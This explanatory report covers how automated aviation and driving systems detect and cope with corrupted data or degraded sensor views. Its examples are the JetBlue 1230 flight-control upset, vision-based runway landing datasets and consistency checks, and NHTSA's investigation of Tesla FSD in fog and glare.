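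On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data that the flight controls need. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive the same day. Airlines had to replace or modify the affected ELACs before an aircraft's next flight, although they could make up to three flights without passengers to get it to a workshop. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the work, according to Airbus (2025).

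The response to the 100-foot drop was drastic because EASA was concerned about larger movements. Its *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (2026) describes the worst case as an elevator movement that overloads the aircraft's structure.

Radiation specialists soon questioned the word "intense". In *Expert comment*, a University of Surrey statement, Ryden and Dyer (2025) pointed out that radiation on 30 October was normal for that altitude. The large solar event came on 11 November, when radiation briefly rose to almost ten times the normal level. The analysis firm Visual Approach (2025) also found no solar flare or burst of protons in the days before the flight, and knew of no aircraft that had pitched down during the November storm.

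These objections count against a solar storm but not against radiation in general. Cosmic rays from outside the solar system reach the atmosphere all the time, and a single particle can flip a bit in a chip from 0 to 1 or back. Engineers call this a single-event upset. Flipping one bit can turn 00000010, which is 2, into 01000010, which is 66. *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, describes a cosmic ray as the most plausible cause. It reports that Airbus tested many scenarios on a simulator with real aircraft parts and ruled out all but this one.

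The lack of incidents during the November storm is also weak evidence, because ten hours at ten times the normal radiation would expose the fleet to only about as much as four ordinary days. SIDC cites an estimate of about 60 errors per hour per gigabyte of memory at the storm's peak, which implies roughly six in normal conditions. If bit flips are that common, aircraft computers must cope with nearly all of them, and the important question is why this computer didn't.

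In a statement about the directive that replaced the emergency one, EASA (2026) partly explained the susceptibility by attributing it to a software update. The affected computers were ELAC B units running software version L104. AeroMorning, an aviation news site, reports that ELAC B computers with earlier software were not affected, so most airlines could fix the problem by returning to the previous version, L103+. The newer directive also allows airlines to use other unaffected computers.

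New software can make the consequences of a particle strike worse, though it can't make a strike more likely. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes the usual defences. Several computers do the same calculation and outvote one that differs, and memory chips correct many flipped bits themselves. Software can add further protection. Daniels helped write the landing-gear software of the Airbus A380, which kept three copies of each critical value, one with every bit inverted. If a particle corrupted one copy, the program could restore it from another. He suspects that L104 added a function whose data had no such protection and that no other channel checked, but he calls this a guess.

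The NTSB's investigation was still open when it published its latest account, which describes the ELAC software design only as a possible contributing factor. Three passengers have sued JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which made the computers. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, they allege that JetBlue already knew of problems with the ELACs, and their lawyers note that the French notice mentions a switchover but not radiation. Both explanations could be true, because a flipped bit could have caused the switchover or occurred during it. A particle strike may leave no physical trace, so investigators may never be able to prove that one occurred.

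### Why correct software was not enough

In the accidents of 2008 to 2019, the automated functions that flew the aircraft into danger, or handed control to the crew, worked as specified. The clearest departure from a specification involved a warning on the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had intended every MAX to display a message when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the delivered software showed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator, and neither of the two that crashed displayed it.

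| Flight | Specified behaviour | Gap in the specification | What redundancy did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish 1951 | Cut power below 27 feet | No comparison of the two altimeters | The right altimeter was correct, but the autothrottle didn't use it |
| Air France 447 | Disconnect the autopilot when speeds are unreliable | Stall warning stopped at very low measured speeds | All three probes iced up together |
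| Qantas 72 | Hold the last good angle for 1.2 seconds | No check when the hold ended | Two sensors were correct, but every computer had the same filter |
| Lion Air 610, Ethiopian 302 | Push the nose down at high angles | No comparison of the two sensors and no limit on repeated commands | The second sensor was correct, but MCAS didn't use it |
| JetBlue 1230 | Not yet published | Possibly no protection for some data | A switch between computers may have accompanied the dive |

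Comparing two sensors would have revealed the fault on the Turkish, Lion Air and Ethiopian flights, though not which sensor was wrong. Detecting the disagreement is enough for MCAS, which can shut off because the aircraft can fly without it. An autothrottle can also disconnect when its sensors disagree, but the crew must notice that it has.

With three sensors, a computer can use the median and keep going. On Qantas 72, the median of 50.6°, 2.3° and 2.3° would have been 2.3°, and the aircraft would have stayed level. Airbus used the median for most other measurements but avoided it for the angle of attack, because the two sensors on the right could be wrong together, as they were on the 1991 test flight. (How much protection extra sensors give depends heavily on whether they can fail together.)

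The specifications also relied on pilots as a final safeguard, often without giving them the information they needed. The Qantas captain identified the bad instruments within two minutes, but Airbus had no procedure for that failure of the reference unit until after the accident. On 27 December 2008, less than three months after the accident, a reference unit on another Qantas A330 failed in the same way.

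## Can camera-guided aircraft cope with degraded images?

The flight computers on Qantas flight 72 could compare three angle-of-attack readings. A camera-guided landing system may have only one camera, but it can check its image against the runway's known dimensions, which can expose some bad measurements. Little is known about how well this check works in fog, rain or glare, because the main open dataset for such systems includes only good-weather images.

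*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) describes vision-based landing as a backup for when satellite navigation is jammed or the usual radio guidance to the runway is unavailable.

### From pixels to a position

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage system. First, a neural network draws a box around the runway, and the system crops the picture to that box. The second stage locates the runway's four corners, and sometimes its edges. The third stage, which doesn't have to be learned, calculates the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation).

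The third stage works by trial and comparison. The system knows the real coordinates ***ξ***ᵢ of each corner, so for any pose it can calculate where the corners should appear. It looks for the pose that minimises

Σ |**y**ᵢ − project(***ξ***ᵢ, pose)|²,

where **y**ᵢ is the place in the picture where the network put corner *i*. A final check decides whether to trust the result.

A simplified example using only the width of the runway's near end shows why small errors matter. A runway *W* metres wide at a distance of *Z* metres appears *w* = *fW*/*Z* pixels wide, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels, so *Z* = *fW*/*w*. LARD 2.0 images have 1,024 pixels across a 60° field of view, so *f* is about 887 pixels. The table assumes a runway 45 metres wide.

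| Distance | Width in the picture | Distance error if the width is 1 pixel too small | Sideways error from a 1-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 m | 6.7 pixels | 1,060 m | 6.8 m |
| 3,000 m | 13.3 pixels | 244 m | 3.4 m |
| 1,000 m | 39.9 pixels | 26 m | 1.1 m |
| 300 m | 133 pixels | 2.3 m | 0.3 m |

The sideways error grows in proportion to distance, and the distance error grows roughly with the square of distance. A real system uses all four corners, but the pattern is similar. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) notes that errors above two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the direction of flight.

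Theau and Ducoffe tested the whole chain, from image to estimated position, on 1,000 images from LARD 2.0. The median position error was 201 metres, or 5.9% of the distance to the runway. When they used the labelled runway corners instead of the network's predictions, the median error was still about 70 metres. Label errors of a fraction of a pixel would be enough to explain that remaining error.

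Fog changes the problem, because it hides the runway at the distances where the geometry is weakest. If visibility is 1,000 metres, the runway markings emerge at about that range, where one pixel is worth 26 metres. But an aircraft flying at 70 metres per second then reaches the runway in 14 seconds, which leaves little time to find it, check the result and correct the path. (Runway lights can be visible from farther away.)

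### What the test images show

LARD 2.0 contains around 110,000 synthetic images of approaches to 260 large airports, at distances of 280 to 6,000 metres. The images come from three collections of satellite imagery and two flight simulators. Satellite imagery can't reproduce clouds and shows night poorly. The simulators can do both, but Bougacha and colleagues used only ideal weather so they could compare the five sources, and left night and bad weather to future work.

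They tested only the first stage, on airports that the detector hadn't seen in training. The detector's mean average precision was 0.97 when a box had to overlap the true one by 50%, and 0.81 when it had to overlap by 75%. So it found nearly all the runways, but many of its boxes fitted loosely. A loose box does little harm if the crop still contains every corner of the runway.

The dataset also includes runways seen from slightly outside the permitted approach path. A detector trained without these runways as targets found 57% of them, and one trained with them found 95%. The second detector also made more detections that counted as false under the strict definition. These "extended" conditions concern the aircraft's position and angle, so the results don't show how well either detector would find a runway through haze.

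A detector trained only on images from the X-Plane simulator did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from four other sources. All of the images showed good weather, so a change in textures and rendering was enough to cause the drop. Training on all five sources gave the best average result. It is not known whether this also prepares a detector for a wet lens.

Theau and Ducoffe came closer to testing degraded images. For each of 100 LARD 2.0 images, a search program looked for the combination of camera roll and contrast that caused the largest position error. With up to 10° of roll and contrast between 0.7 and 1.4 times normal, the search took two seconds per image to push the median error past 1,000 metres.

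That figure describes the worst case the program could find, so it is a poor guide to a typical flight. Theau and Ducoffe also counted a missed runway as an error of 5,000 metres, although a real system would detect that it had no position. Their software changed contrast across the whole picture, which is a crude substitute for weather because fog obscures distant objects most and glare can erase part of the scene. Theau and Ducoffe describe LARD 2.0 as varied in weather, which contradicts its makers' account.

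The system was most fragile within about 2,600 metres of the runway, where a roll of around 15° made it fail on 90% of images. Farther out, it took a roll of about 30° to cause the same failure rate. The training data may be partly responsible, because LARD 2.0 limits roll to 10° over the last 2,500 metres and allows more before that.

Real images of bad conditions exist, but the largest set described in recent work is private. In *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026) used 8,125 photographs from approaches to 115 airports, taken by day and night and in various weather. They measured how accurately a network found runway corners and edges, but left the accuracy of the aircraft's estimated position to future work.

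| Work | Images | Lighting | Bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bougacha and colleagues | Synthetic | Day | Absent |
| Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* | First version of LARD, mostly synthetic | Varied | Outside the dataset's intended conditions |
| Theau and Ducoffe | LARD 2.0 | Contrast changed by software | Absent |
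| Fritsch and colleagues | Real | Day and night | Real |

### A network that estimates its own error

The 2025 study by Valentin, Katz and colleagues had a network predict two things for each corner coordinate, its value and a standard deviation *σ*, which states how far off the value is likely to be. In simplified form, training minimises

*e*² / (2*σ*²) + ln *σ*,

where *e* is the actual error. If the error is 2 pixels, a stated *σ* of 2 gives a penalty of 1.2. An overconfident *σ* of 0.5 gives 7.3, and an evasive *σ* of 10 gives 2.3. The network therefore does best when its stated uncertainty matches its real errors.

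The team used 10,093 images for training and 1,261 for validation. Three versions of the network had average errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels. The uncertainty estimates of the version they examined most closely were nearly right, but needed to be about 20% larger to match the errors. The errors were measured in crops of 224 by 224 pixels. When a runway was too large to fit, the team shrank the picture, so one pixel of error could cover several pixels of the original.

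In their 2026 study, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues trained a different network on LARD 2.0, and its errors on test images had a median of 1.9 pixels and a mean of 4.4. They attribute the higher mean to larger errors on a minority of images in which the runway was heavily hidden or partly out of the frame. Those images matter most here, but they have little effect on the median.

### Checking the corners against the runway

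A network can assign high confidence to a badly wrong answer when an image is unlike those it trained on, so its own uncertainty estimate isn't enough. Valentin, Katz and colleagues added a check borrowed from satellite navigation, where a receiver needs four satellites and can use a fifth to test whether the measurements agree.

Four corners provide eight numbers, two for each corner. The pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation, which leaves two numbers' worth of surplus information. The system finds the pose that fits best, calculates where the corners should appear from there, and adds up the remaining differences *r*:

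*q* = Σ (*r*ᵢ / *σ*ᵢ)².

If the errors are as large as the network estimates, *q* follows a known distribution, and a high value indicates that something is wrong. With two surplus numbers, *q* exceeds 13.8 by chance in one picture out of 1,000. At 30 pictures per second, a limit of 13.8 would cause a false alarm about every 33 seconds if the errors in successive pictures were independent. A practical system would need to use a higher limit or require several failed checks in a row before raising an alarm.

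In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No position of the aircraft could make a runway of the known length look like that, so *q* was large and the check rejected the result. The researchers then simulated the same mistake in every validation image, and the resulting values of *q* were clearly separate from the normal ones.

This result is useful for foggy approaches, because fog hides the far end of the runway first and a network could mistake the last visible stretch for the end. But the test added only one kind of error, of one size, to good predictions and did not degrade the images themselves.

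### What the check could miss

The check can only find errors that a change in pose couldn't produce. If a knocked camera mount, for example, shifts all the corners 5 pixels to the right, the picture looks like one from a camera turned by 0.3°. The corners still fit together, so *q* hardly changes. Valentin, Katz and colleagues acknowledge that the check weakens as the errors of different corners become more correlated, and that it can't detect a fault at all if the correlation is perfect.

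An error that looks like a change in position is more dangerous. Seen from 1,100 metres instead of 1,000, the near end of a 3-kilometre runway looks about 9% narrower and the far end about 2% narrower. A film of water that distorted the image in roughly this way could add 100 metres to the estimated distance without raising an alarm. Random damage is unlikely to match this pattern exactly, but it only has to match to within the network's uncertainty estimate.

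The check has a second gap because it divides each error by the network's reported uncertainty, *σ*. Suppose a corner is 5 pixels from where the best-fitting pose puts it. It adds 25 to *q* if *σ* is 1 pixel, but only 1 if *σ* is 5 pixels. If fog makes the network less certain and the network correctly reports this, the check tolerates larger errors, so the system also needs a limit on *σ* itself.

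A parallel runway with the same dimensions passes the check too. About 64% of the images in LARD 2.0 come from airports with parallel runways, so Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues added a small coloured block to the top corner of those images to tell the network which runway to find. A system in flight would need to get this information from the crew or the flight plan, and haze that hides the intended runway but not its neighbour could still make the system confuse the two.

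If one corner is hidden, the check is no longer possible, because the other three provide six numbers for six unknowns and leave no surplus. Dirt on the lens could hide a corner, and a normal landing always does, because the near corners leave the frame shortly before touchdown. Fritsch and colleagues therefore trained their network to find five lines on each runway as well as the corners. In their training images, 94% of the lines were at least partly visible, compared with 85% of the corners. The extra lines could restore some of the surplus, although whatever hides a corner may well blur an edge too.

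Finally, the corners in an old picture still fit together perfectly. If the system treats a picture that arrives half a second late as current, its position estimate for an aircraft flying at 70 metres per second will be off by 35 metres.

### Two flights on Mars

NASA's Ingenuity helicopter, which flew on Mars from 2021 to 2024, had a problem in flight with mistimed pictures. Its navigation software used conventional algorithms, not a learned model. A downward-facing camera took about 30 pictures per second to correct the drift of the helicopter's inertial navigation. The software used each picture's timestamp to predict where features on the ground should appear, and treated any difference between their predicted and actual positions as an error in its estimate of the helicopter's position, speed or tilt.

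On Flight 6, in May 2021, the helicopter lost one picture about 54 seconds after take-off, and every later picture carried the wrong time. At 4 metres per second, the helicopter moved about 13 centimetres between pictures, so a one-frame mismatch would make the ground appear out of place by that distance. The software kept correcting errors that didn't exist, and the helicopter swung back and forth, tilting by more than 20° at times.

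NASA's helicopter landed safely within about 5 metres of its target. According to NASA, the flight controller had a large stability margin, and the software was designed not to use the camera during the final part of the descent. NASA chose that design because dust might obscure the view near the ground, but it also protected the helicopter from bad time stamps. An aircraft landing on a runway can't easily do the same, because it most needs an accurate position in the last few seconds.

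The pictures from Ingenuity's last flight, in January 2024, were probably fine, but they showed smooth ripples of sand with few rocks or other features to track. NASA's investigators concluded that the navigation system most likely misjudged the helicopter's horizontal speed, so that it landed while moving sideways, hit a sandy slope hard and broke its rotor blades. They reconstructed this from limited flight data. On Earth, fresh snow could cause a similar problem by covering a runway's markings and edges.

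### What European guidance asks for

In its current guidance on machine learning, published in March 2024, EASA asks developers to define an operational design domain for the part of the system that contains the learned model. Developers use this definition to decide which training data to collect and to monitor the data in operation. A developer who trains on clear daytime images should therefore limit the system to clear days, and the system needs some way to recognise when those conditions end.

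Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, describe supervision of environmental conditions during operation as mandatory under the certification guidance. Their examples of what to monitor include lighting, rain, snow and fog. A clock can enforce a daytime limit, but a fog limit requires an estimate of visibility along the camera's line of sight. (Carmakers face the same problem of judging whether a picture is still good enough.)

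Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues interpret the guidance as calling for monitoring of the model's input, its output and its internal representation of the scene. The runway check covers the output. For the internal representation, they broke the network's activity down into 512 recurring patterns and found that 34 of them were enough to tell whether a picture contained a runway. Given one crop with a runway and one without, their monitor would rank the one with the runway higher 96% of the time. They didn't test the harder case of a runway half hidden by fog.

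The guidance also limits how critical a learned component can be. Aviation assigns parts an assurance level from A, for parts whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. EASA initially accepts no machine-learning items at levels A or B. A system that lands an airliner automatically in poor visibility would normally need one of those levels, so the guidance can accommodate cameras that assist pilots but not yet cameras that replace the existing landing aids. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have shown that conventional assurance methods work up to level C for a few uses, such as recognising runway signs, and that higher levels need new methods.

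More test flights alone can't close that gap, because showing with 95% confidence that a system meets aviation's one-in-a-billion target would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure. Even a perfect score on 1,261 independent images would show only that the failure rate on images of that kind is probably below 1 in 420.

EASA is still preparing binding rules. In November 2025, it proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal, still to come, will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next guidance, which covers "advanced automation" for the first time, including operations with no person present.

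In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests questions to ask developers, two of which apply directly to degraded images. One is whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, and the other is how the operator will detect a decline in performance after the system enters service. For vision-based landing, the published tests on LARD images are not yet enough to answer either question.

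## Can a system tell that it cannot see, and what should it do then?

EASA's question about how an operator will detect a decline in performance also applies to cars, which may have only a few seconds to respond to one. A system can look for degradation in the sensor's hardware, in the data or in the model that interprets the data. Each method detects some kinds of degradation and misses others.

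### Checking the sensor and the picture

The simplest checks test the hardware. A camera can number its frames and report its temperature and supply voltage. It can also read a few rows of pixels under a metal shield, which should be almost black, so a rise in their values reveals growing electronic noise. A lidar can measure the power of its own laser, and a radar can feed a known signal into its receiver. These self-tests find broken parts, but a camera pointed at the sun passes all of them because nothing in it is broken. They can also be slow. One car in the Virginia Tech tests took about 15 minutes to display an error for a covered radar.

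Software has to examine the picture to find dirt or glare. If a third of the pixels where the road should be are at their maximum value, the camera is overexposed. Dirt stays in the same place while the scene moves past, so a patch that hardly changes over 100 frames on a winding road may be dirt. The software has to exclude the car's own bonnet, which also stays in the same place. Neural networks can also learn from labelled pictures to mark each patch as clean, blurred or blocked. They work best on the kinds of dirt they trained on, and a thin, even film of condensation has no edges for them to detect.

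Fog removes contrast at a predictable rate, so software can estimate visibility from two similar objects at different distances. If a lane marking 20 metres away has 55% of its clear-air contrast and another 40 metres away has 30%, the fog's extinction coefficient is

*β* = ln(0.55 / 0.30) / (40 − 20) ≈ 0.03 per metre,

which corresponds to a visibility of about 100 metres. Only the ratio of the two contrasts matters, so the software doesn't need to know how the markings look in clear air. But the estimate covers only the air as far as the second marking. It can't reveal a fog bank 200 metres down the road.

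### Checking sensors against each other, and the model against itself

A system can compare two sensors that cover the same area. If the radar detects a car 60 metres ahead and the camera detects nothing there, one of them is wrong, though the radar may have detected a car that isn't there. The system can also compare detections with a map. If the camera usually detects a certain road sign from 150 metres away and today detects it only from 60, the view is poor even though the detection succeeded. On an empty road without signs, the system has nothing to compare. If the same spray has blinded both sensors, their outputs will agree, so comparing them won't reveal the problem.

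Other methods look for signs of uncertainty in the model. An ensemble, for example, is a group of separately trained networks that run on the same picture. If five networks estimate the chance of a pedestrian at 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the system has good reason to slow down. In dense fog, however, all five might estimate 0.02, because they learned from clear pictures that a smooth grey patch contains nobody.

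Unfamiliar-input detection compares a picture with the training data. The network reduces each picture to a list of numbers, ***z***, and a common way to measure how unusual the list is is the Mahalanobis distance,

*D* = √((***z*** − ***μ***)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (***z*** − ***μ***)),

where ***μ*** is the average list for the training pictures and **Σ** describes how the numbers vary, separately and together. With a single number, *D* is simply the distance from the average in standard deviations. If the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 10, a foggy picture with a value of 15 has a *D* of 3.5.

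A picture can be unfamiliar but still readable, such as one of a carnival float crossing the road in sunshine. A picture that is familiar but unreadable is more dangerous, because an alarm that detects unfamiliar pictures may stay silent. Adding thousands of foggy pictures to the training data can make a model better in fog but this kind of alarm worse, because fog becomes familiar even when it hides every pedestrian.

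### Why a model can be confident about a blank picture

Many networks turn their raw scores *z* into probabilities with the softmax formula:

*P*(class *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ).

The probabilities always add up to 100% across the network's list of classes, which usually doesn't include "too degraded to tell". For example, a network might sort patches of a picture into road, vehicle and pedestrian. A blank patch contains none of the features the network learned, so the scores may depend almost entirely on constants set in training. If most training patches were road, those constants might be 4, 0 and 0, which would give "road" a probability of e⁴/(e⁴ + 1 + 1), or about 96%. That number reflects how common road was in the training pictures, not what is in the scene.

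An object detector reports only what it finds, so it may return the same empty list for a washed-out picture as for a clear picture of an empty road. The planning software then doesn't get even a low-confidence box to act on.

Engineers can calibrate a model by rescaling its confidence, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are right. But they choose the scale using a particular set of pictures, and it may not work in weather missing from that set. Most of the small vision-language models that Fauzan and Surya tested stayed fairly confident in fog so thick that their answers were no better than guesses.

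### Asking models what they can observe

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ObsDriveBench*, tested whether multimodal models recognise what their sensors can't show. They took more than 1,300 moments from real drives in normal weather, rain, sleet, snow and fog. For each moment, a model received a camera picture and two overhead views drawn from lidar and radar data, and answered multiple-choice questions, over 13,000 in total. For each sensor, every object is labelled fully observable, partly observable or unobservable.

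The table shows the share of correct answers for three existing models and for ObsDrive, a small model that the team trained on the same kinds of question.

| Question | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-VL-32B | ObsDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How observable is this object to this sensor? | 43.6% | 54.5% | 34.2% | 66.3% |
| Which sensor observes it best? | 19.4% | 27.7% | 44.1% | 46.6% |
| Do the sensors agree? | 59.4% | 82.4% | 60.7% | 81.0% |
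| Where is the risk? | 53.3% | 68.3% | 60.1% | 61.3% |
| Is this path safe? | 54.5% | 72.3% | 79.2% | 99.0% |
| Which fallback action is right? | 92.2% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.4% |

On the first question, Qwen did no better than chance and GPT-5 not much better, since random guesses among the three possible ratings would be right about a third of the time. Nearly all the models did well at choosing a fallback action, such as slowing down. Yan and colleagues conclude that models respond cautiously without fully recognizing what is risky.

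The high fallback scores may mean less than that. A model that always picks the most cautious option could do well on such questions without examining the scene, but it would also stop a car on clear days. One result suggests this may be happening. Adding lidar and radar barely changed how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller model, chose the right fallback, from 93.8% with the camera image alone to 94.7% with all three.

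Weather doesn't explain the poor observability scores either, at least for the two best-known models. GPT-5 was right 39.6% of the time in normal weather and 53.6% in sleet, and Gemini did about as well in fog as in normal weather. The question itself seems to be hard for them. GPT-5 was weakest on radar, whose overhead views look little like ordinary photographs. (The weather results need some care, because they list identical figures for two other models, probably by mistake.)

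Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had an advantage because it refined the labels that other models had drafted, although people checked the resulting questions. ObsDrive improved from 41.3% before training to 66.3% after it on the first question, which suggests that models can learn to judge observability. Its rise from 52.2% to 99.0% on safe paths is less convincing, because it may partly have learned to spot how the team constructed the unsafe paths.

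### Misses and false alarms

A degradation detector fails if it gives no alert when the sensors are too degraded to rely on (a miss) or gives one when they are good enough (a false alarm). Most detectors calculate a score and raise an alert when it passes a threshold, so moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

In a simple example, the score averages 0 in good conditions and 2 in degraded ones, and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both. One minute of driving in 100 is degraded. Over 10,000 minutes, three thresholds give these results:

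| Threshold | Misses, out of 100 degraded minutes | False alarms, out of 9,900 good minutes | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1,571 | 5% |
| 2 | 50 | 225 | 18% |
| 3 | 84 | 13 | 54% |

At the lowest threshold, the driver gets a false alarm about every six minutes and will soon ignore every alert. At the highest, false alarms are rare, but the system misses five degraded minutes out of six. Because good conditions are much more common than degraded ones, even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct alerts.

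Better detection improves the trade-off. If the score averaged 4 in degraded conditions, a threshold of 2 would miss only 2 of the 100 degraded minutes, with the same 225 false alarms. Waiting for several frames to give the same result also removes many false alarms, but a vehicle moving at 30 metres per second travels 30 metres during a one-second wait.

### How early the warning has to come

Whether a view is good enough depends on the car's speed. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react travels 75 metres before braking. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres, so the car needs 150 metres to stop. If a stationary lorry comes into view at 100 metres, the car has 25 metres left for braking and hits the lorry at about 88 km/h.

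The highest speed from which a car can stop within a distance *d* is

*v* = −*aτ* + √(*a*²*τ*² + 2*ad*),

where *a* is the braking rate and *τ* the reaction time. For 100 metres, a 2.5-second reaction and the same braking, that gives about 23 metres per second, or 82 km/h. The next table adds a poorer road surface and an automated system that reacts in half a second.

| Distance at which the obstacle is detected | Driver, braking at 6 m/s² | Driver, braking at 4 m/s² | Automated system, braking at 6 m/s² |
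|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 49 km/h | 44 km/h | 78 km/h |
| 100 m | 82 km/h | 72 km/h | 114 km/h |
| 150 m | 108 km/h | 94 km/h | 142 km/h |

The safe speed depends on the distance at which the system detects the obstacle, which can be shorter than the visibility. The detector in the earlier fog example reached only 77 metres when visibility was 100 metres. If the driver relies on it, the safe speed drops from 82 to 68 km/h.

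Slowing down takes distance too. A driver travelling at 30 metres per second who brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, needs about 170 metres to slow to 23 metres per second, including the distance covered while reacting. The warning therefore has to come about six seconds before the car reaches the fog. A detector that measures only the quality of the current picture may give its first alert when the car is already in the fog.

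### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Late warnings are central to an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that needs a driver's constant supervision and uses only cameras to detect the road ahead. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened the investigation on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes.

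In all four crashes, a Tesla had entered an area of poor visibility with FSD engaged, from causes such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury. The car in the fatal crash was a 2021 Model Y and the other three were Model 3s, according to the CarComplaints article *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

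By 18 March 2026, when the agency finished this first stage, the count had reached nine crashes, still with one death and one injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the stage, reports that Tesla introduced a degradation detection system in 2021, when it began to drop radar. But in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

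Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This doesn't mean it would have prevented them, since an earlier alert might still have come too late. In March, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

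The agency then moved to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage that often comes before a recall. The analysis covers all vehicles equipped with FSD, an estimated 3,203,754, whether or not they are known to have failed. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the analysis, raises concerns about both the original and updated detection systems and adds six recent incidents for study. So far the agency has made findings about individual crashes, but it has not established the alleged safety defect in the detection system.

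The nine crashes don't give a crash rate. NHTSA believes there may be more, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for them. It has since asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for a breakdown by weather, so the mileage alone can't show whether FSD crashes more often in fog than people do.

### "Radar Saves Us" and Tesla's position

On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 further requests, several of which concern the problems of timing and thresholds described above. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how long the system takes to recognise each kind of poor visibility and then alert the driver. It also asks for counts of correct alerts, misses and false alarms, and for any trade-offs Tesla observed when it reduced unnecessary braking.

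NHTSA has also asked Tesla why it changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. A driver looking away from the screen is likely to miss a silent message, though a gentler alert can be a reasonable response to frequent false alarms.

The request that attracted the most attention concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that the company had already given to NHTSA. The agency considers it relevant to changes in the detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras, and wants the emails, tests and data behind it. The document's contents are not public. Its title doesn't prove that Tesla regards dropping radar as a mistake, because it could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical case, as the Romanian technology site Playtech points out in *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”*.

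Tesla says publicly that cameras are sufficient. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes chief executive Elon Musk as saying that vision had become so good that radar made the signal-to-noise ratio worse, and that people also drive with their eyes. Tesla has also said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the problem of glare.

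Tesla's website states that drivers must actively supervise FSD and that it doesn't make the car autonomous. But NHTSA asks Tesla whether several bolder public statements match what the system can do, including a claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's claim that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes either statement has less reason to take over in fog.

Tesla had until 12 August to reply, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight requests, including the one about "Radar Saves Us". By early December the agency had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation. Tesla has begun to release FSD version 15. In release notes reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the company promises better speed handling in bad weather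 and a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions. The 25-fold figure is for driving in general and can't be applied to fog or glare alone.

### Slowing down or handing over

When a system detects that its view is poor, the mildest response is to slow down. A false alarm then causes little delay. A car that drives for a minute at 23 metres per second instead of 30 loses 14 seconds. Developers can therefore set a low threshold for slowing down and a higher one for more drastic responses, which avoids part of the trade-off between misses and false alarms. But a car much slower than the traffic around it risks being hit from behind, and no speed is safe if the cameras show nothing at all.

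Handing over to the driver helps most when the driver can see better than the system, such as when mud covers a camera but the windscreen is clean. In fog, the driver's view may be no better than the camera's. A handover also takes time. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping, which covers cars that let the driver stop watching the road, normally allows the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", such as a controlled stop. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 300 metres in 10 seconds, so it would have to alert the driver long before it reached the fog.

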